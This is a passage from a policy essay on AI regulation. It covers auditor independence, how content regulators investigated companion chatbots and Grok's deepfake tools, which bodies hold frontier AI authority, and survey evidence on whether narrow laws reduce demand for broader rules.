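This investigation covered an unusually complicated incident, so a routine test before release could cost much less. Still, few small auditing firms could spend $400,000 on model use for one client. AB 1405 may add to their costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The state could subsidise the register, but a high fee would favour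 large accounting firms over specialist testers.

### Auditors who depend on the company

AB 1405 addresses the obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors can't review their own work, have a financial stake that would impair their independence, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous year. Individuals also can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

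The client can still pay for the audit. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this arrangement in a randomised experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often falsely reported that the factories met pollution limits. In the experiment, the researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced pollution.

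None of the three Californian laws requires random assignment or central payment. SB 813 gives auditing bodies a further reason to be lenient, because they propose their own benchmarks when they apply for designation and a developer can choose the designated body with the easiest ones. It also makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant evidence in a lawsuit, so a lenient assessment could help a developer in court. The agency can counter this by setting demanding criteria and withdrawing designations from bodies that do not meet them.

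METR's investigation shows a kind of dependence that rules about money don't address. METR took no payment beyond the credits, but it needed OpenAI's permission to see anything. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published findings, except the scope and terms of the work. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with companies and that its wish not to discourage future cooperation "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and redaction.

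A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, since an auditor wouldn't need the company's goodwill to be allowed back. SB 1119 gives child-safety auditors this right for documents. If a later frontier law extended it to models and internal records, it would remove an obstacle that more training for auditors can't remove.

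## What regulators learn from enforcing content rules

METR could examine OpenAI's records only because OpenAI agreed, but regulators can often demand records by law. Enforcing rules on deepfakes or children's safety gives them practice in doing so. A content law might therefore help frontier regulation, because the agency that enforces it would already know how to question AI companies.

An agency's capacity to regulate has several parts that outsiders can observe:

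- technical staff who can test an AI system themselves
- legal power to demand information
- a steady budget
- experience of bringing cases
- working relations with the companies
- authority over how a company develops a model, as well as over what the model produces

Authority over model development is the power content regulators most often lack. It is also the most important power for frontier law, because a model can be dangerous before its release.

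### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots from seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers from a company even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they approve chatbot characters, what they do with personal information from conversations, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

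Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all train large general-purpose models, so FTC staff could learn from their answers about testing how such a company decides a product is ready. But these inquiries are slow. The FTC sent similar orders about social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

The FTC learns much less about AI from enforcing the Take It Down Act. As the 48-hour removal duty took effect in May 2026, the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to a dedicated complaints site. An investigator has to establish that the victim sent a valid request, when the platform received it, and whether the image was still up 48 hours later.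 These steps are the same whether the image was made with Grok or Photoshop.

In 2022 the FTC accused WW, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting data from children under 13 through a diet app without their parents' consent. The settlement made the company delete the data and destroy any algorithms it had built from them. The same remedy could in principle force a frontier developer to scrap a model. But it depends on how the company obtained its training data, so it would not apply to a dangerous model trained on lawful data.

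The agency is also shrinking. It had about 1,300 staff at the start of 2025, and that year it asked Congress for about $384 million and 1,100 staff for the following year. Its staff also review mergers and pursue ordinary fraud.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can usually demand documents before deciding whether to sue, and they have more experience with cases against AI companies than anyone else in American government. State consumer-protection laws also let them challenge a product's design if the company told customers the product was safe. But their offices employ mostly lawyers and would normally hire outside experts to test a model.

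One episode suggests that child-safety work can give regulators influence over a frontier developer. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, which they could do because a nonprofit controlled the company. They wrote to OpenAI about the deaths behind the Raine and Adams lawsuits and said its safeguards had not worked. The next month they accepted terms that kept a safety committee under the nonprofit, with the power to halt a model's release.

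This is real authority over development, but the officials got it from charity law. Concern about a child probably strengthened their position, but they would not have had the same authority over Google or Meta, which no nonprofit controls.

### Ofcom and eSafety

Britain's Ofcom has several hundred people working on online safety, and the law lets it recover the cost through fees on larger companies. In September 2026, it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding information request (Ofcom, 2026). A frontier AI regulator would also need the power to penalise companies that don't answer its questions, since developers would otherwise have little reason to answer awkward questions about their testing.

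Some of Ofcom's work is close to AI evaluation. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), last updated in August 2026, describes a plan for its researchers to query several generative AI systems that summer and record whether the answers could harm children. They would use APIs, the connections that software developers use, which make it easy to run thousands of queries. Ofcom has also investigated Novi, an AI companion service, over its age checks (GRC Report, *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*).

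Australia's eSafety Commissioner has moved further into AI. The office opened in 2015 to deal with online bullying of children, and Parliament extended its remit to adults in 2017. In 2023 the government raised its core budget from about A$10 million to A$42.5 million a year. In October 2025 eSafety used legal notices to ask four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, how they protected children. Companies that don't answer risk fines of up to A$825,000 a day.

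eSafety also wrote industry standards that cover some generative AI services and sites that distribute models, to limit child sexual abuse and terrorist material. These standards let it influence what developers do before anyone complains about an image. Its history supports a modest version of the claim that content laws lead to frontier AI regulation. Within about ten years, an agency set up to help bullied children came to regulate AI models, though still for the content they produce.

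### The Grok investigations

The clearest test of what content regulators can learn about a model came in 2026, when agencies in several countries investigated Grok's image tools. xAI, now part of SpaceX, launched its image generator, Grok Imagine, in July 2025. Grok's image tools reached all users that December, according to the Virginia complaint described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users of X, the social network under the same ownership, could then give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. MLT Aikins' *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization* reports that at one point Grok was generating over 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour.

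Britain's regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal images, taken proportionate steps to keep them off the site, and removed them quickly. It sent binding information requests the following week and more later. In February and March its researchers used their own accounts to see how Grok behaved on X. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such cases, calls this a behavioural audit.

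The law limited what Ofcom could investigate. Suppose a man uses Grok on X to undress a photograph of a colleague, and the result appears in a public reply. Other users can see it, so X's duties apply. If he makes the same picture in the separate Grok app without sharing it, those duties don't apply. If the picture is pornographic, the app may need age checks, but these would only keep children from using it. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it therefore could not investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images.

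The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, took on the job of examining how xAI developed Grok. It could do so because xAI may have used personal data to develop the model, and because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data.

Ofcom's evidence did show a different fault, which was that accounts that had not passed an age check could see some pornography on X that should have been behind one. X fixed this, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about children to focus on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) listed the case as still open at that point, nine months after it began, with no provisional decision.

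Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the first to finish his case. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) records that the case began on 15 January, and the findings came out on 11 June. Dufresne found that xAI did not complete its assessment of the image generator's privacy risks until March 2026, eight months after launch, and that the assessment did not accurately reflect those risks. He concluded that X Corp. and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law and recommended suspending the image generator until it had proper safeguards.

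The companies disputed the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and restricted the tool. The most complete investigation therefore produced only recommendations. The companies accepted some of them, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. Dufresne could not make them accept the rest because the commissioner has no power to compel compliance, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

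The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission would examine whether X should have sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's features. A late or missing report would be a breach regardless of what images Grok later produced.

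Very large platforms must also publish a report each year assessing their risks. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three reports X had published assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was part of X or closely related to it, and that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving integrated AI products out of their reports. The case was still pending on 3 December.

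Oregon and Virginia sued several SpaceX companies on 23 November under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) similarly accuses SpaceX of knowingly designing the product without necessary protections. The company says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. If the courts don't dismiss the cases, the states' lawyers can demand internal messages about those design choices.

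The regulators learned more about how xAI managed risk than about how its model works. That knowledge is still useful, because an official who has caught a company assessing a product's risks eight months late will know to ask for dated drafts of the risk assessments behind an SB 53 report. But journalists provided one of the most revealing details about xAI. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

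### Learning to read a risk assessment

The European Commission has the most practice at judging companies' written assessments of their own risks. It planned to have about 200 people enforcing its platform law by the end of 2025, and a research centre in Seville gives them technical help with algorithms. On 3 December 2026 it reached a preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

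The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for not examining particular tricks that scammers reuse, such as AI-generated videos of public figures promoting investments. It also finds that the risk stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still reply, and the Commission may change its findings.

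The same approach would help an official reviewing a frontier developer's safety framework. The official could check whether the company had considered known methods of attack and had changed its safeguards after earlier failures. The Commission could compare Meta's reports with millions of real advertisements, but there is no such record for biological risk.

### Where governments put frontier authority

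Governments have not given the new work of frontier regulation to content regulators, which may suggest that enforcing content rules is not the natural preparation for it. Six bodies now hold the main frontier responsibilities in California, New York, the European Union, Britain and the US federal government.

| Body | Where it sits | That organisation's background | Role in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
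| California Attorney General | State Department of Justice | General law enforcement | Sues developers that break SB 53 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | State government | Fires, earthquakes and other disasters | Receives incident reports and risk summaries |
| RAISE Act office | New York Department of Financial Services | Supervision of banks and insurers | Oversees large developers and reports every year |
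| EU AI Office | The Commission's digital department | Technology policy, research funding and platform law | Can demand documents and test models; the Commission can fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | A taskforce set up in 2023 | Tests models by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Measurement and technical standards | Tests models by agreement |

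None of the six grew out of a content regulator. The EU AI Office comes closest because it belongs to the same department as the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, so the two groups could easily share staff and knowledge. But the office replaced a part of the department that had worked on AI policy and research, and its powers over models come from the AI Act.

New York made the most surprising choice when its legislature put the office for the RAISE Act, the state's frontier law, in an agency that sends examiners into banks. The law takes effect in January 2027. Since 2017, the agency has required financial companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. RAISE sets the same limit for safety incidents, and CSIS notes that rules on data breaches and critical infrastructure sometimes use it too. Bank examiners are used to inspecting companies before they fail, which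 is closer to frontier oversight than checking whether a website has removed a picture.

In Washington, alarm about hacking drove the recent expansion. CSIS reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities in April 2026, the White House briefly considered government review of models before release. Its June executive order made the review voluntary. CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All of these companies sell products that children use, but the agreements concern national security.

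Britain and Australia offer a fairer test than the United States, because each had a specialist online safety regulator it could have chosen. Britain set up its frontier taskforce outside Ofcom in 2023, the year Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025 and put it in the industry department, although eSafety was already questioning chatbot companies. Neither government seems to have considered experience with content the main qualification. They may also have wanted a body that companies would see as a scientific partner, so the choice doesn't prove that the experience is worthless.

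State attorneys general are the main regulators who enforce both content rules and frontier AI rules. California's enforces both SB 53 and SB 1119, and New York's enforces the state's first companion chatbot law and the RAISE Act. Lawyers who have spent a year on a chatbot case will know which teams at a company keep the safety records and which executives approve a release. This would save time in a frontier case. In California, though, frontier incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, so the lawyers with the most experience of AI companies do not receive them directly.

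Regulators have said little about applying what they learn from content cases to frontier models. In its February statement on Grok, Ofcom said it was helping the British government decide how to regulate chatbots, and that any change to its powers was a matter for ministers and Parliament. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said the Grok case showed that privacy law needs fines and binding orders. Both regulators described gaps in their powers, and neither presented its investigation as preparation for overseeing frontier models. A content case can show legislators that a law is too weak, which may help frontier regulation more than any skill the staff gain.

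### When content work gets in the way

Content enforcement can also make an agency worse at frontier regulation, most simply by occupying its staff. Ofcom said narrowing the Grok case would let it proceed in a "timely and efficient way", which suggests that even a large regulator could not pursue every part of the case at once. If an agency has ten engineers who understand language models, they can't work on a frontier investigation while they are testing age checks on pornography sites.

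Much of the work also trains people in moderation, or how a platform finds and removes bad posts. After Ofcom accepted commitments from X on hate and terrorist content in May 2026, X began sending it quarterly reports. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* says the first showed X reviewing reported posts faster, though Ofcom still had doubts about how well X removed illegal ones. The European Commission has also secured changes to Meta's complaints system, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

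A moderation specialist checks whether a post is illegal and how long it stayed up, but a model evaluator has no post to start with. CSMaP makes a related point that age-check laws assume a site already has material to classify, while a chatbot has none until someone types a question.

The most serious drawback of enforcing content rules may be political, because companies that dislike rules on speech can present the regulator as a censor. In 2024 eSafety ordered X to hide videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X refused to block them worldwide, a judge declined to extend a temporary order against it, and eSafety dropped the case. In 2025 the message board 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court after receiving its information requests. So even requests for information, the power a frontier regulator would need most, can lead to a dispute about free speech.

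The European Commission also faces opposition from the American government. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States is joining the effort to overturn the fine. Vergnolle says that American officials are pressing Europe to scale back enforcement of the whole law.

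These fights are a good reason to keep frontier testing out of content agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly three times eSafety's, but it can't force an American company to hand over a model, so it depends on cooperation. If the institute were part of Ofcom, a developer whose parent company was fighting an Ofcom fine would have an obvious reason to withhold its next model.

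## Whether a narrow law reduces public demand for a broad one

Regulators can apply their experience to frontier AI only if a legislature passes a frontier law, and legislators are more likely to do that if voters keep asking for one. The *pressure-valve effect* is a fall in public or political demand for broader rules caused by passing a narrow one. Leicht's warning that age gates let everyone treat the matter as settled depends on this effect. Nobody has measured it for AI, but experiments on a similar effect in climate policy have had mixed results.

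### Reassurance, credit and boredom

The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the classic account in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that regulation often gives an organised industry what it wants in practice, such as gentle enforcement, while giving the scattered public the feeling that someone is in charge, and that people stop demanding action once they feel reassured. Laws that change little but reassure the public that a problem is being handled are called *symbolic legislation*. *More than Symbols* (Tallent, Jan and Sattelmayer, 2026) notes that Edelman saw political symbols mainly as tools that elites use to pacify or distract people, and that much later research shares this suspicion.

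The Take It Down Act is more than symbolic on deepfakes, because it requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours. But such a law can still be symbolic as regulation of AI in general if voters hear that Congress has "acted on AI" and assume that someone is also checking whether models can help with weapons.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns what a solution would require, and gradually loses interest as another issue takes over. Interest can fade in this way even if no law is passed. Downs also thought that the agencies and programmes created during the burst of attention usually outlast it, which gives some support to the claim that narrow laws are a stepping stone to broad ones.

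The political scientist Allan McConnell has written about placebo policies, which governments adopt when they are under pressure to act on a problem they can't easily solve. These policies address a problem's visible symptoms but not its causes. An age check that most 14-year-olds can get around would probably be one.

These theories involve three separate effects, each of which requires different evidence to detect. First, voters may feel that the problem is solved, in which case fewer of them would say in surveys that they want a frontier law after a narrow one passed. Second, legislators may feel that they have already claimed the credit. A senator who can tell parents about a deepfake law gains less from a second AI law, even if the parents still want one, so this effect could occur without any change in public opinion. Third, attention may move elsewhere. That would probably happen eventually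 anyway, so the narrow law is a cause only if attention fades faster than it would have without it.

Newsom's veto of AB 1064 looks like the credit effect, since he could point to SB 243. But campaigners kept pressing and won SB 1119 within a year, so SB 243 evidently had not satisfied the demand for child-safety rules.

### Nudges and the carbon tax

The closest experiments test whether offering a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything, makes people less willing to support a tax. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six such studies in 2019.

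In the first study, 201 Americans read about two climate policies. One was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The other was a nudge, in which electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The respondents then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could choose the tax or nothing, and 70% chose the tax. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge.

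Later studies described the tax as more expensive, switched to retirement policies, or changed the question order. The percentages below show support for the tax or, where the topic is retirement, for expanding social security.

| Policies | Respondents | Stronger policy alone or first | Nudge also on offer, or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green nudge, carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
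| The same, stressing the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| The same, stressing the tax's cost, repeated | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement nudge, carbon tax | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Green nudge, carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Retirement nudge, social security, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Green nudge, carbon tax, policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Retirement nudge, social security, policy-school alumni | 320 | 64% | 54% |
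| Green nudge, carbon tax, order varied again | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Excluding the mismatched pair, support fell in all nine comparisons. Four of the nine falls were not statistically significant on their own, and the first study was so small that the true fall could have been anywhere from 2 to 29 points. But the pooled result for the environmental studies is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The mismatched pair is the most useful row for AI. A nudge about pensions did not change support for a carbon tax. A nudge reduced support for the tax only when both dealt with the same problem, so people were not simply tired of policies or satisfied that the government was doing something. Whether a chatbot law reduces support for a frontier law may therefore depend on whether voters think the two address the same problem. Voters who see AI as a single problem might feel that the chatbot law has dealt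 with part of it, but those who see chatbots as a child safety issue and engineered viruses as a national security issue have no reason to feel that way.

The effect ran in only one direction. Respondents who considered the carbon tax first were just as willing to support the nudge, at around 86%. If AI policy works the same way, a legislature could debate frontier rules first without reducing support for its child-safety bill, but the opposite order might reduce support for the frontier bill.

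The effect also appeared among the policy-school alumni, most of whom had graduated from master's programmes and over half of whom had held a job that influenced public policy. That makes it harder to argue that legislators would be immune, though answering a survey is very different from voting on a bill.

### Household chores and corporate promises

People's own actions can also reduce their support for government policy. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan, where the government had asked households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Respondents randomly chosen to first report what they had done to save energy were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel attributes this to the exercise making people feel that they had made enough progress.

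Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a milder intervention, in a New Zealand survey of 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks", or smallholdings. Some of the owners read that individual action on energy and waste was important for the climate. Reading this reduced their support for climate policy in farming. It was more likely to reduce support for climate policy than for biodiversity policy, so the effect was again greatest close to the original topic.

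Neither experiment involved a law. The study closest to testing an industry concession is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which examined how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond when companies promise to restrain themselves. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, presumably because people then saw fewer bad actors for a law to catch.

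This is probably the most worrying result for supporters of frontier law, because activists know and care about the subject and still eased off. A company could offer a minor concession to get the same response. However, a voluntary promise makes government action seem unnecessary, while a statute shows voters that the government can regulate the industry and may make them more willing to ask for regulation again.

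The public can also sensibly demand less regulation if a voluntary programme has fixed the problem. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation sometimes saves money, provided that companies are sincere and not just trying to improve their image. This reasoning doesn't apply to deepfake laws and catastrophic risk, because removing an image from a website does nothing to reduce the chance of a biological attack.

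### How the effect goes away

In their last study, Hagmann and his colleagues also tested two messages that might prevent this loss of support. Support for the carbon tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among people who considered the nudge first. It was 72% in a third group, which also saw the nudge first but learned that the nudge would make little difference because most emissions come from other sources. It was 73% in a fourth group, which read that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message made people like the nudge less.

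This is encouraging for a legislator who wants both kinds of AI law, and it is easy to copy. The sponsor of a chatbot bill could say at the signing that it does nothing about weapons or loss of control. But the correction worked on people who read it seconds before they answered. Voters who see a headline about a governor protecting children from AI may never hear the correction, and the governor has little reason to dwell on what the law leaves out.

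Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed the evidence for several remedies, including presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Padilla, SB 243's author, did roughly this by presenting the law as a foundation for later rules.

Crowding out may also be rarer than the early studies suggest. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, such as when the policy seemed to put its costs on individuals instead of industry.

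That condition matters a great deal here because a carbon tax raises the price of petrol and heating, so a nudge gives people an excuse to avoid something painful. Voters have less need of an excuse to avoid a frontier law, since it costs the average voter nothing they would notice and the companies that pay for it are unpopular. Hagmann's results only partly support this reasoning. Telling people about tax cuts restored support, but in an earlier study the nudge reduced support by about the same amount whether or not the description stressed the tax's cost. In Malhotra's experiments, companies would have borne the direct cost of regulation, yet their promises still reduced demand for it. The lower cost to voters therefore probably weakens the pressure-valve effect without removing it.

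### Symbols that help

Tallent and colleagues tested the reverse of Edelman's idea, asking whether symbolic policies could make burdensome ones more popular. They surveyed 2,010 people in France about two unpopular climate measures. One would lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, and the other would ban domestic flights where a train could make the trip in under five hours. Some respondents read that the government would also make officials take trains within France, or restrict private jets. Neither addition would do much to reduce emissions, but support for the lower speed limit and the flight ban rose.

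Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* (2026) reports a later experiment with over 2,600 people. In it, 49% supported the lower speed limit by itself, compared with 75% when ministers would also restrict their own travel and 74% when the wealthy would also lose their private jets.

The first survey asked respondents how far they agreed with a government announcement, which for some of them contained both measures. Someone who strongly supports grounding private jets might approve of the whole announcement while still disliking the speed limit. Hagmann's studies are a cleaner test of whether one policy changes support for the other, because people could accept or reject each policy separately.

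The mechanism also only partly applies to AI. In interviews, French voters complained that politicians and the rich escaped the sacrifices they demanded of everyone else. The symbolic policies addressed that complaint, but a chatbot law would address a different one. It might still help if it convinced people that the government would stand up to AI companies, since Tallent and colleagues also found that symbolic policies made the government more credible. They suggest that this explains why their result differs from Malhotra's, since a public policy aimed at elites sends a different message from a company's own promise.

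### Early measures that build support

A more hopeful theory is *policy sequencing*, which means passing policies in an order that makes the later, stricter ones easier to adopt. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) develops the idea using Germany and California. The German government guaranteed generous payments for solar and wind power. Companies built more panels and turbines, which became cheaper, and the people who made or owned them then had a financial reason to support stronger climate policy.

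*What stands in the way becomes the way* (Legal Planet, 2018), written by a member of the team, argues that policymakers should identify the barriers to a strict policy and choose an early policy that removes them. It does not argue that every small step leads to a bigger one. The barriers include the fear that other places will benefit from one government's climate action without paying for it.

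A narrow AI law should therefore be judged by which barriers to frontier law it removes. The Take It Down Act does little to remove them, since it hardly changes the cost of testing a frontier model and creates no industry that would profit from frontier rules. SB 1119 does more because it gives auditors a commercial reason to want more auditing, and they may lobby for it. Large developers might also become a little less hostile to outside checks once they have paid for the staff and systems. None of these effects depends on voters, so a narrow law could still lead to frontier law even if it also reduced some of the public demand for broad regulation.

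Evidence from climate policy appears to support sequencing. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) records which of eight types of climate policy the G20 economies and other large emitters had adopted in each of six sectors. Countries that eventually priced carbon did so after adopting nearly every other type of policy, and the move took between 5 and 18 years on average. Countries with more policies in place also tended to set a higher carbon price.

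But carbon pricing is the hardest of these policies to pass, so it would tend to come last even if the earlier ones did nothing to help. The same problem arises with the Take It Down Act and SB 53. According to the study, causation could run either way, because a government that already plans a carbon price may pass subsidies first to ease its impact. The study also excludes Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland and Denmark because their policy records were incomplete. These countries adopted carbon pricing early, so they are the most likely to have done it without a long series of earlier policies. By the end of 2020, only about 40 countries had a national carbon price, so many governments had adopted some of the earlier policies without going on to price carbon.

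Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, studied whether existing climate policies affect voters' support for stricter ones. In June 2021, around the time of a Swiss referendum on climate law, they showed 1,511 voters pairs of policy packages with randomly chosen taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights. Voters who said that existing green subsidies had influenced their behaviour were more willing to accept high carbon prices. Those who lived near more charging stations for electric cars were more supportive of carbon prices on transport specifically.

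Montfort and colleagues say this correlation does not prove cause. People who worry about the climate are more likely to take a subsidy for a heat pump and also more likely to accept a tax, so the subsidy may have had no effect. The referendum itself is a useful check. After years of subsidies, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected the amendment, which included a contested carbon price on motor fuels. Two years later, 59.1% approved a law that relied on subsidies instead. Swiss voters seem to have liked the subsidies without wanting the next step.

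As in Hagmann's pensions result, the charging stations mainly affected support for policies on closely related problems, whether they raised or lowered it. If voters see harm to children and catastrophic risk as separate problems, a chatbot law might neither increase nor reduce public support for frontier law, which would be consistent with the two kinds of law developing independently.

### What people think about AI

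*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on competing AI worries. They tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation, as critics of AI companies often say. They did not test whether a narrow law reduces demand for a broad one. In three online experiments in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about catastrophic AI risk, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout.

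The sample was 10,800 people, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. That essay treats the result as support for a general rule that concern about one AI risk doesn't come at the expense of another. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* crowd out attention to present ones.

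The study measured how reading about catastrophic risk affects concern about present harms, but the pressure-valve effect runs in the other direction, from present harms to demand for rules on catastrophic risk. Participants also read about a danger, not about a law that dealt with it, and such a law might reduce worry about the first danger even if news of a second one does not. The study is therefore decent evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry about AI, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when a legislature seems to have dealt with one of their worries.

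Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people because the subject is unpleasant, exponential growth is hard to grasp, and people can't picture how they would be involved. They tested messages about jobs, relationships and mental health on 1,063 people and found these more promising. If they are right, campaigners can get more public attention by talking about harms in people's everyday lives, as Weiss also believed of child safety. But someone alarmed about a teenager's chatbot may ask for parental controls, and a test that measures concern doesn't show whether that person would also support a law on biological weapons.

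Polls suggest that broad AI rules already have strong public support. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that 73% wanted robust regulation of it. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act between the two surveys, but their questions were too different to attribute the gap to the Act.

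Support is so high that a majority might remain even if a narrow law reduced it substantially. The biggest fall in Hagmann's studies was 19 points, which would take support from 73% to 54%. A drop in the intensity of support is a more realistic worry. Most people who tell a pollster that they support AI regulation will never call a senator about it, and a frontier bill needs those who would. If a chatbot law satisfied a few thousand angry parents and they stopped campaigning, the polls would barely change, but the frontier bill might lose its most effective supporters.

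### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tells people a child-safety or deepfake law has passed and then measures their support for frontier rules. It would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give everyone the same short description of harm to children and of catastrophic risk, and then divide them at random into five groups:

- one reads nothing more
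- one reads that their state has passed a chatbot law
- one reads that the chatbot bill failed
- one reads that the law passed, and that it doesn't cover weapons or loss of control
- one reads that the state has passed an unrelated law, for instance on road safety

Everyone would then say whether they support a frontier law like SB 53 and whether they think the government has done enough about AI. Lower support in the second group than in the first would support the pressure-valve claim, while higher support would be the first direct evidence from public opinion for the stepping-stone claim. The group that read about the failed bill would show whether defeat makes people angrier, which matters because campaigners have to compare passing a narrow law with losing one. The fourth group would test Hagmann's remedy, and the last would detect any general feeling that the government is busy enough.

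The sample would need to be bigger than in most of the climate studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, or 7,000 in all. They should also measure effort, perhaps by offering respondents a button that sends a message to their legislator. They should ask the same people again three months later, because an effect that fades in a week would matter little.

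Such an experiment would still overstate the effect in one respect, because everyone in it would learn about the law. If hearing about a chatbot law lowered support for frontier rules by 15 points, but only one voter in five heard about it, support across the electorate would fall by 3 points.

Pollsters could also study the effect of real legislation by asking the same question in several states before and after their legislatures vote on chatbot bills. If support for a frontier AI law fell 6 points (from 72% to 66%) in states where the bill passed and 2 points (from 71% to 69%) in states where it narrowly failed, the estimated effect of passage would be a 4-point drop in support. This estimate assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states if no bill had passed, which is more plausible when the votes were close.

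Neither design would show whether legislators stop pursuing broader regulation once they can take credit for a narrow law. To find out, researchers could count how many members who voted for a chatbot law later sponsor or support a frontier bill, and compare them with similar members in states where the chatbot bill failed. They could also test the five versions on officials. Malhotra and colleagues have shown that this is practical, and their survey of government officials served as the pilot for CivicPulse, a standing panel.

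## Why AI companies endorse narrow laws and oppose frontier rules

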